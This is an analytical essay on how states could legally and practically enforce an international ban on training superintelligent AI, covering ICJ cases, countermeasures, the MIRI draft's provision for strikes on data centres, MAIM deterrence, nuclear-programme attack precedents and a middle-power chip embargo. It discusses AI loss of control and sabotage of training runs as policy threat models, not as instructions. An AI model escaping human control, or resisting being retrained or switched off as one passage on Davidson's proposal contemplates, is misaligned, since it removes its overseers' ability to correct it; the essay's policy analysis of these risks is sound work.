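Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argued in 2025 that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a grave danger does not justify inaction. Even if they are right, a government could claim to meet this obligation with licences and safety tests, without banning training above 10^24 FLOP.

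The coalition might also be unable to bring a holdout before the ICJ, which decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France, which was testing nuclear weapons above ground in the Pacific and had never joined the 1963 treaty against such tests. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not appear. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the case continued, but France kept testing.

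The case ended in December 1974 without a ruling on whether the tests were lawful. French leaders had publicly promised to stop testing above ground, and the court held that this promise was legally binding. A similar declaration might suit a holdout that is willing to stop but does not want to be seen joining the coalition.

### Pressure that needs no consent

Most of the coalition's measures need no special legal authority. Lawyers call acts that are unfriendly but legal, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid, retorsion. In 1986 the ICJ found that customary law does not oblige a state to keep trading with another, but it still ruled against the American trade embargo on Nicaragua because the embargo breached the two countries' treaty of friendship and commerce. Coalition members could therefore refuse to sell chips, close cloud accounts and deny visas, unless a treaty, such as a trade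 agreement, forbids it.

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that becomes lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The United States believed this violated an aviation agreement and moved to suspend some Air France flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal found the American response permissible.

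A state normally has to ask the wrongdoer to stop and offer to negotiate before it takes countermeasures. Countermeasures must be proportionate and intended to secure compliance rather than to punish, and they may not involve force. A coalition could use them to suspend an aviation treaty or freeze a central bank's reserves, which international law normally protects.

Countermeasures also require an earlier violation, and a state that never joined the ban doesn't violate it by training a large model. The coalition would have to show that the holdout had disobeyed the Security Council, broken a customary rule or failed in its duty to prevent harm. If it couldn't, its countermeasures would be illegal, and the holdout could respond with countermeasures of its own.

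Even if a state violated its obligations, states it had not directly injured might have no right to take countermeasures. The International Law Commission deliberately left this question open in 2001. The ICJ's climate opinion treats the duty to protect the climate as owed to all states, so any state may demand that a violator stop, but this does not settle whether it may also take countermeasures. Governments disagree. In 2019 Estonia supported collective countermeasures against cyberattacks, while France said international law did not allow them.

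Practice may be moving towards Estonia's view. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments that Russia had not attacked froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Some lawyers regard this as a precedent for collective countermeasures. A coalition could argue that superintelligence endangers every state, but being in danger does not necessarily count as a legal injury.

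A government can sometimes plead necessity instead, which does not require an earlier violation. It must show that breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary used this plea after it abandoned a dam project with Czechoslovakia in 1989, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The ICJ said in 1997 that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but it found the dangers Hungary cited too uncertain. By that standard, a 10% risk of extinction might not be enough.

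### Comparing the routes

A coalition could cut off chip sales immediately while asking the General Assembly to request an ICJ opinion on the duty to prevent harm from AI. It should also draft a Security Council resolution in advance. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 within weeks of the September 11 attacks because they had removed most political resistance, and a serious AI accident might create a similar opportunity.

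| Route | Whom it binds | Who can block it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written acceptance of a particular duty | The state that accepts it | That state | Weeks or months |
| Security Council resolution | All UN members | Any permanent member, or seven members withholding their votes | 17 days for Resolution 1373, seven months for Resolution 1540 |
| Customary rule | All states except persistent objectors | Capable states that don't follow it | Years or decades |
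| Peremptory norm | All states | A sizeable group of states that reject it | Probably decades |
| Duty to prevent harm | All states already, but its application to AI is untested | A holdout can refuse to go to court | 28 months from request to opinion in the climate case |
| Retorsion | Nobody, as it only applies pressure | Suppliers that keep selling | Hours or days |
| Countermeasures | Nobody, as they respond to an earlier violation | Coalition members that doubt their legality | Days or weeks after a violation |

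## Sabotage and military force as a last resort

A holdout with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run despite sanctions and a Security Council order. To stop the run, someone would have to disable or seize the hardware. Article XII of the MIRI draft sets out when a party may do that.

### When the MIRI draft allows an attack

Any party may take Protective Action if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing ASI in breach of the agreement's rules, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Scher and colleagues list trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as steps to try first. But a party may skip these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large training run can take less than a month, so most real cases would probably qualify.

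Immediately, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publicly state the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once those conditions are met. The attacker may not annex territory, take resources or try to change the government. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the work has ended, when the holdout verifiably gives up its chips, or when the attacker itself decides the threat has passed.

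Other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards and can call for sanctions against a party that misused the article. But nobody has to approve an attack beforehand. If India joined the ban and Pakistan did not, India could bomb a Pakistani data centre based on its own reading of the evidence. The review would also be useless against the United States or China, because each has a veto on the council.

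The phrase "credible evidence" needs a much stricter definition. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators later found no stockpiles. A data centre could be even harder to judge, since the same chips can run chatbots one week and train a model the next. The coalition's technical body should have to confirm the evidence before anyone attacks, except in an emergency.

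### Deterrence between rivals

Sabotage might also become common without a treaty. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

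A government that did not expect superintelligence to kill everyone would still have reason to threaten sabotage if it feared a rival's dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff built on such threats may be the default. It describes an escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

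Critics doubt that governments could meet those conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* concentrates on the first of them, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is sceptical of the whole idea. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that rivals must be able to detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that projects may become so resistant to covert sabotage that only missile threats remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies where no side would gain by changing only its own) and therefore invites miscalculation.

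Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of how states would see what their rivals are doing.

A ban would ease that problem somewhat. A fixed training limit is a clearer threshold than a "bid for dominance", and inspections inside member states would free intelligence agencies to watch the few capable states outside the ban. The coalition would also be much stronger than most holdouts, so it would not need the balance between rivals that MAIM depends on.

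### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Apart from action the Security Council authorises, the main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and asserts that self-defence against ASI may have to be pre-emptive.

The classic test for striking first comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it in December 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the principle but insisted that its raid had met the test.

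Lawyers still disagree about how much room Article 51 leaves:

| View | When a state may strike first | A dangerous training run with six months left |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Never, because an attack must already have begun | Illegal |
| Imminence | When an attack is about to happen and nothing else would stop it | Probably illegal |
| Last opportunity | When waiting would lose the only chance to stop an expected attack | Arguable |
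| Preventive | When a serious threat is still developing | Legal |

A UN panel of senior officials and diplomats supported the imminence view in 2004 and said that states that fear more distant threats should go to the Security Council. The Bush administration had defended something close to the preventive view in 2002, but most governments reject it.

All four views assume that somebody intends to attack. A government training a large model may believe it can control the result and have no plan to harm anyone. The law of self-defence is therefore a particularly poor fit for MIRI's main fear, an accidental loss of control. A coalition would have a better self-defence argument against a holdout that planned to use an obedient superintelligence to disarm its neighbours. If that argument were weak, the coalition could not rely on the plea of necessity instead, because necessity cannot excuse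 aggression.

Cyber operations are easier to justify legally. Code that physically wrecks machinery probably counts as a use of force. Secretly spoiling a training run might not, but it could still violate the target state's sovereignty.

### Whether parties can authorise an attack on an outsider

States cannot use a treaty to remove a non-party's legal protection from military force. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties override its duties under any other treaty. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and lawyers generally include the ban on aggression among those norms. The parties could promise to defend each other, as NATO's members do, but NATO's promise also applies only if there is an armed attack.

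A member of the ban could agree in advance to let others disable its illegal data centres. The African Union's founding treaty has a similar provision, which lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide or war crimes. Lawyers dispute whether such consent would still count if the government objected when the time came. A government outside the ban could also invite the coalition in, as it might if it discovered a foreign laboratory on its territory that it could not shut down alone.

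A coalition might decide that human survival justifies an illegal strike. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's permission, and an independent commission later judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. Admitting that a strike would break the law seems better than writing a treaty that declares it lawful, because other groups of states could use the same method to declare their own strikes lawful.

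### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously.

Iraq then began a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium. A scientist who later defected said its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, though other experts have questioned his reliability. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one. Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq lost its plutonium route to a bomb and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

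Bombing missed much of the secret programme during that war because the attackers did not know where it was. Inspectors found and dismantled it afterwards, but only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

Syria's nuclear programme did not recover after September 2007, when Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate, and there is no good evidence that it tried again. The programme had depended on a foreign supplier and a single building, while Iraq had many scientists of its own.

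Israel's silence may have helped too. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018, so Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had less need to respond. Article XII's public statement would make this kind of restraint harder, unless the attacker delayed the statement for security reasons.

### Iran

The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them within about a year. The 2015 nuclear deal took far more centrifuges out of service, about 13,000. In return, the UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran in January 2016.

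The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran began breaking the deal's limits a year later. When an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a mountain. After more sabotage in April 2021, it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. In 2026, President Trump was still threatening to strike the mountain site, known as Pickaxe, according to *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran* (2026), a report by JINSA, a Washington group that advocates a hard line on Iran.

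Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium probably survived under the rubble (DePetris, 2025, *Iran escalates nuclear stand off*). Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that Russia and China could not veto, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September (FDD, 2025). Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

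In November the International Atomic Energy Agency's board demanded information about the uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on restoring inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations, and killed its supreme leader. Iran fired on Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz. By November, the Pentagon put the war's cost to the United States at $48.3 billion.

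The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June. Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under international supervision, and the United States would end its sanctions and those of the UN (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). Fighting resumed within two weeks. The two sides were still negotiating quietly in November (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

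The 2026 attack was probably not a last resort. Iran had offered in earlier talks to dilute its 60% uranium, the same step that later appeared in the memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* accepts that the offer was inadequate as it stood but treats it as a starting point for bargaining.

The attacks probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but outsiders now know much less about the programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

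### What a strike on a data centre would achieve

A large data centre is easier to find than a centrifuge plant because it uses far more electricity. It is also fragile, since its chips depend on constant power and cooling. Damage would also last longer, because a holdout cut off from chip suppliers could not replace its hardware, whereas Iran could make new centrifuges at home. A strike would therefore achieve much more if export controls were effective.

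Even a successful attack might leave a holdout with enough chips to train large models. If a holdout had 100,000 H100s and lost 80% of them, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about five months instead of one. The government could also move the surviving chips underground or spread them among civilian buildings, as Iraq and Iran did with their equipment.

The model itself is harder to destroy. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on a portable drive, and engineers save copies throughout training. If an attack interrupted a run that was 80% complete, the holdout could resume from a saved copy elsewhere and do only the last fifth. Its engineers would also keep what they had learned. The best time to strike would therefore be early in the run, when the legal case is weakest and the evidence is least certain. An attack might be too late once the holdout had finished building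 a superintelligence.

Many data centres also handle hospital records or process payments, so destroying one could harm people far away. Under Article XII, attackers are to limit such harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, and forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Seizing chips or disabling them remotely would be better where possible.

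### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

Besides the United States and China, seven states have nuclear weapons: Russia, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when other states attacked their nuclear programmes, so those cases are a poor guide to what would happen if a coalition bombed a Russian data centre.

A state's nuclear weapons do not deter every attack on it. India struck Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers on the ground that June. Neither attack led to nuclear war. But both happened during wider conflicts, and a government that considered its AI programme essential to its survival might react more violently.

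The decision to attack would depend heavily on estimates that nobody can check. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and an attack would halve that chance but carry a 1% risk of starting a nuclear war. The attack removes five percentage points of extinction risk, so someone who trusts these figures could defend it. If the project's risk is 0.5%, the attack removes 0.25 percentage points of extinction risk and adds a 1% risk of nuclear war, which looks reckless.

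France is a useful test case because it has nuclear missiles and the strongest AI company outside the United States and China. It is hard to imagine NATO allies bombing Mistral's site near Paris, and French leaders would know that. The coalition would have to rely on withholding chips, bargaining and perhaps cyber operations. Cyber operations could still escalate the conflict if malicious code spread to military systems, so the coalition should keep sabotage well away from anything connected to nuclear weapons.

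### Whether to state the threat openly

The best argument for an explicit threat is that a penalty can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated, but they prefer to write theirs down because deterrence is central to their plan and a written rule can also include limits. They especially want to deter leaders who wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

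An open threat has drawbacks even if nobody carries it out. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that threatening an illegal attack is itself illegal. Some governments might refuse to join an agreement that permits bombing. A holdout would have more reason to hide its chips, and perhaps to seek nuclear weapons. A threat that plainly did not apply to France would also look like a rule for weak states only.

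Threats can undermine inspections too. In November 2026, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). This may be partly an excuse, but Iran has some reason to worry, because inspectors' reports could help an attacker choose targets.

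A threat of force from a coalition led by the United States and China would also be hard to believe if China opposed using it. China joined Russia in warning against renewed military action in Iran, according to The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026).

A narrower public commitment would keep much of the deterrent effect. The coalition could announce that it would immediately ask the Security Council to authorise force if a state exceeded the training limit and refused inspection. It should also promise not to attack any site that inspectors could enter and monitor continuously. A holdout would then be safer if it admitted inspectors, whereas Iran today sees itself as safer without them.

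## When the state that refuses is the United States or China

The United States and China hold about 82% of the world's AI computing, and Scher and colleagues call their participation "key to any AI agreement". A coalition without one of them would face a holdout that already has frontier AI companies, nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council. Neither government has proposed a ban, so anyone trying to start one today would also face this situation.

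The middle-power draft starts from that situation. Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens wrote it for countries such as Germany, Japan and India, which have economic weight but could not win an AI race on their own. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes it to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. He praises it as an honest account of what it would take for middle powers to change what the superpowers do, but he thinks it would be impossible to persuade the governments concerned to accept it.

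### How the middle-power draft would work

The draft has no inspection system of its own. It is meant to accompany rules like those in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, and it deals with how a fairly small group of states could push all other states into accepting them.

Governments would sign the agreement, but it would take effect only once the signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, they would not have to penalise anyone. This would let them show each other that they are willing to act, without provoking Washington or Beijing while the group is still weak.

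After activation, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also list specific kinds of dangerous AI research and set a further penalty for non-members that conducted each kind. These penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target could not easily retaliate against one of them alone.

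In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The legal basis for that claim is as weak as it is for the MIRI draft's Protective Action, and the target could be the world's strongest military power.

The authors hope that penalties like these would never be needed against both superpowers. Each new member would make it harder to stay out. Eventually one superpower might join because joining would leave the other almost alone and hurt it badly.

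### Who could reach 20%

The table gives approximate shares for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Members | World GDP | World population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 3.7% | 12% |

The EU and India, with 21.5% of world GDP and 23.3% of world population, could activate the agreement by themselves, but only narrowly. If France stayed out, they would have about 18.6% of GDP and would need Japan or Britain to join in its place.

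India matters more than any other country because of its population. The rich countries in the table's first three rows have 30% of world GDP but only 9% of the world's people. Without India, they would need all four of the large developing countries in the last row to pass 20% of world population. India has refused to sign either the NPT or the nuclear test-ban treaty, and Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil helped found China's AI cooperation organisation in July.

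The thresholds also don't measure control over chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have about 7% of the world's GDP and under 3% of its population, so they could not activate the agreement even though they could do the most damage to an American AI programme. The EU and India could activate it without Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory or Japan's photoresist. A third condition, requiring members to control some essential stage of chip production, would make more sense than a higher GDP threshold.

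### What a chip embargo would do to the United States

Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents, more than all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Nearly all of it depends on TSMC, so if Taiwan stopped shipping chips for a year, American companies would miss out on more computing power than they had at the start of that year.

But they would keep the chips they already had, which at the end of 2025 came to around 14 million H100-equivalents. Running together at 40% of their top speed, those chips could complete 10^28 FLOP in three weeks and 10^29 in about seven months. If superintelligence takes less computing than that, the embargo would come too late to prevent it.

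*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), the companion paper to the middle-power draft, accepts that countries like Taiwan and the Netherlands could only delay a superpower, which would probably build its own supply chain in "a handful of years". That estimate seems too short for EUV machines, which China has been trying to replace since 2019. It is more plausible for the rest of an American supply chain. TSMC already makes Nvidia processors in Arizona, American factories have ASML machines, and ASML depends on light sources from its American subsidiary. Memory would be harder, because Micron, though American, makes most of its chips in Asia.

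MIRI is confident about dealing with outsiders because it assumes the coalition would control advanced chips, factories and cloud access. Middle powers have many of the factories but little of the cloud computing capacity. If the United States responded by cutting their companies off from American data centres, much of their AI industry would stop working. Even Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

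The chip-producing states also rely on the United States for their defence. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan. European armed forces depend on American satellites, transport aircraft and other "strategic enablers", as FES calls them. Taiwan is in the worst position, because an embargo on the United States would anger the only country likely to help it against a Chinese invasion. Leicht agrees that states in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

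### How both superpowers press chip states

The Netherlands has already come under pressure from both the United States and China. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, makes simple chips. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave for the company to avoid American export restrictions. On 30 September, the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions. Four days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where most of its chips are finished. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

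The Netherlands backed down within two months in the dispute over Nexperia, even though the company's chips cost a few cents each and have nothing to do with frontier AI. A decision to stop servicing ASML's machines in China or the United States would provoke a much stronger reaction.

Washington has also pressured Taiwan to help reduce American dependence on Taiwanese chips. In September 2025 the Commerce Secretary proposed that half the chips America needs be made domestically. Taiwan refused, but in a trade deal the following January its companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American production in return for lower tariffs. A future Taiwanese embargo becomes less effective as more factories are built in Arizona.

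Brookings expects that Washington would react even to a much milder middle-power project that aimed only to keep some independent AI capacity. It could put conditions on chip licences, tighten cloud contracts, use its security relationships or threaten semiconductor tariffs. Japan, South Korea and the EU already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. The State Department drafted a letter, possibly never sent, telling other governments that joining Pax Silica is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft seems to be aimed at China's organisation, but its wording could easily cover a coalition to ban superintelligence.

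American power over AI services is less one-sided. The US government can cut off its allies' access overnight, but American AI companies then lose customers, and other American companies may lose the service too. In June 2026, the government issued an export directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its leading models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the order.

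### Whether members would stay together

One reader of the middle-power draft objected that the United States could ignore the coalition's promise to share costs and pressure members one by one, which would make leaving early attractive. A co-author called this a good point that the first version had not dealt with, and said that very heavy penalties for leaving might help.

The coalition would find it hard to make such penalties heavy enough. The United States buys nearly a fifth of South Korea's exports, and the EU buys about a tenth. If the coalition consisted mainly of the EU and India, South Korea would risk more trade by staying than by leaving, and its government would also have to consider the American troops stationed there. A larger coalition could threaten heavier penalties, but its members would be punishing a friendly state for giving in to pressure they also faced.

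Recent trade disputes are mostly discouraging. *Why Middle Power Coalition Strategies Fail Against Great Powers* attributes such failures to unequal power, economic dependence and defection, and cites the lack of coordination against American tariff threats as an example. In July 2025 Japan, the EU and South Korea each made a separate deal with President Trump within about a week. In January 2026, however, he threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland and dropped the threat days later, after the EU had begun preparing to retaliate. Other factors probably contributed, including his talks with NATO's secretary-general, but the episode suggests that the EU can hold together when the territory of a member state's kingdom is at stake.

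The author who replied to the objection also thought penalties would not be enough unless leaders really believed in the danger. This is probably right, because a government that joined the ban for better trade terms would leave if offered better ones. Washington would have much less to offer leaders who thought that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence.

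### Acting before a superpower is in a hurry

The paper warns that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, because it would accept enormous temporary costs for a chance of total victory. In the earlier example, a government comes out 100 ahead by refusing to join. If an embargo costs it 10 a year, it should give in if it expects to need 15 years to build superintelligence, since the embargo would cost 150, but carry on if it expects to need only two, since the embargo would cost 20.

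Penalties should therefore start early, but that is when middle-power governments have the least reason to accept their cost. The draft's fixed list of breaches partly addresses this problem, since members would agree on the penalties before knowing how much imposing them would cost.

Miller found that sanctions rarely stopped nuclear programmes that had already started, and American and Chinese frontier AI projects are well under way. The leading companies in both countries would breach the MIRI draft's training limit from the first day.

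The author quoted above expects economic measures to slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously. Few of the likely members have nuclear weapons, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* itself calls deterrence of this kind "exceedingly shaky". Few American leaders would believe that France would accept its own destruction to stop a training run. A nuclear threat also can't be increased gradually, and it is hard to define exactly which AI research would trigger it.

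### If only one of the two refuses

The coalition would be much stronger with one superpower inside it, but its problems would depend on which one.

| Holdout | What the coalition could withhold | What the holdout would keep |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Taiwanese processors, Korean memory, Dutch machines, Chinese rare earths | About 14 million H100-equivalents, most frontier companies, power over dollar payments |
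| China | American chips, foreign memory, machines, servicing and materials | About 2 million H100-equivalents, a weaker but growing chip industry, rare earths |

(The computing figures are for the end of 2025.)

If China refused, the coalition would look like today's export controls with fewer gaps. Japan and the Netherlands could join without breaking with their main ally. It would be harder to persuade the United States to stop its own companies while Chinese ones continued, because it would be giving up its lead in exchange for a delay. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. Controls on memory chips and chipmaking machines might lengthen this, but Huawei's 2026 output could already support a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

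If the United States refused, the coalition could in theory withhold nearly everything needed to make new AI chips. But Japan and Taiwan would have to join China in an embargo against the country that protects them from China. Either seems unlikely to do so unless it had already lost faith in American protection. China would also have to stop its own programme while it was behind, and rely on an embargo by American allies to hold the United States back.

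### Bargaining for a share instead

Tom Davidson argues for nearly the opposite strategy in an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and he thinks the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. He therefore argues that middle powers should keep supplying chips and, in return, ask for guaranteed access to the best AI for both their companies and their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, using American AI widely and investing in the companies that make it.

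For the bargain to work, the allies need a credible alternative, which Davidson says can only be China. If Washington denied them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. He admits that governments would not consider this today. The Netherlands might eventually make such a threat, but Taiwan hardly could.

The United States might also break the deal once it no longer needed its allies. Davidson suggests "kill switches" that would let the allies destroy American data centres if that happened. As a fallback, middle powers would demand that superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be binding only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the system, which Davidson acknowledges might seem insane to Americans. The plan begins as ordinary diplomacy but would need measures about as extreme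 as those in the middle-power draft.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls siding with one superpower a "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its weaker ally. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%. The middle-power draft also depends on several steps succeeding, since the coalition must form, survive retaliation and then persuade a superpower to stop before it builds superintelligence.

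The choice between them depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to escape control. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Guaranteed access to the system is worth little if that danger is large, but bargaining looks better if it is small, because the United States would find it much easier to share its AI than to give it up. Davidson does want middle powers to demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, but thinks the United States might refuse, particularly if the risk of losing control seems low.

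A government that is unsure could take a middle course and offer to keep supplying machines or memory in return for access to current models, advance notice of the largest training runs, and permission for its own experts to inspect those runs. This would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but Washington could agree to it without halting its companies, and the inspectors' findings might help persuade other governments that a ban was justified.

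## Judging whether the United States, China and their allies could restrain everyone else

If the United States and China both joined, the coalition would start with most of the world's AI computing power, and MIRI's plan depends on this. The two countries would agree first, draw most other states in with rewards, and stop the remaining developers by cutting off their supply of chips or, ultimately, by seizing or destroying the chips they have. Whether this would work depends on how much power the two countries have over each holdout and whether they would keep using it together.

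### The comparison with wartime alliances

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to alliances that rivals formed against a common enemy. Athens and Sparta stopped fighting each other to resist a Persian invasion. Britain and the United States fought alongside Stalin's Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The essay argues that threats alone would not stop superintelligence, because some governments and companies would want it whatever the risk, so states that want to survive would have to make building it impossible. It also notes that US spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40% of annual GDP, which shows how much a government will pay when it believes in a threat.

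These cases are good evidence that governments can cooperate without trusting each other, but the enemy was usually already attacking. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and changed sides only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. A ban on superintelligence would have to start before anything comparable happened. MIRI accepts that the threat may not look clear today but expects it to become clearer.

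Several of the alliances also broke down. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottoman Empire in 1573, less than two years after it helped Spain defeat the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto. Russia left the First World War in March 1918. Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, when both were supposed to be fighting Japan. A ban might have to last for decades, but by the essay's dates, none of its seven examples lasted more than ten years, and three lasted about two.

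The United States and China would also have to stop their own companies before they could credibly stop anyone else's, whereas the Allies didn't have to disarm themselves to defeat Germany. MIRI imagines that one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Those beliefs would be a much weaker basis for an alliance than an invasion was.

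### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three summits in 2026. In Beijing in May they talked about guardrails but signed nothing, and in September American chips licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue that month as part of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit soon afterwards, the two governments agreed to hold further rounds and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official accounts match on both points but name the talks differently. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026),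 calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the channel's American name doesn't mean that the governments are discussing AI smarter than humans at everything. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

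Trump and Xi also want different things. On the day they met in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always be "under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)).

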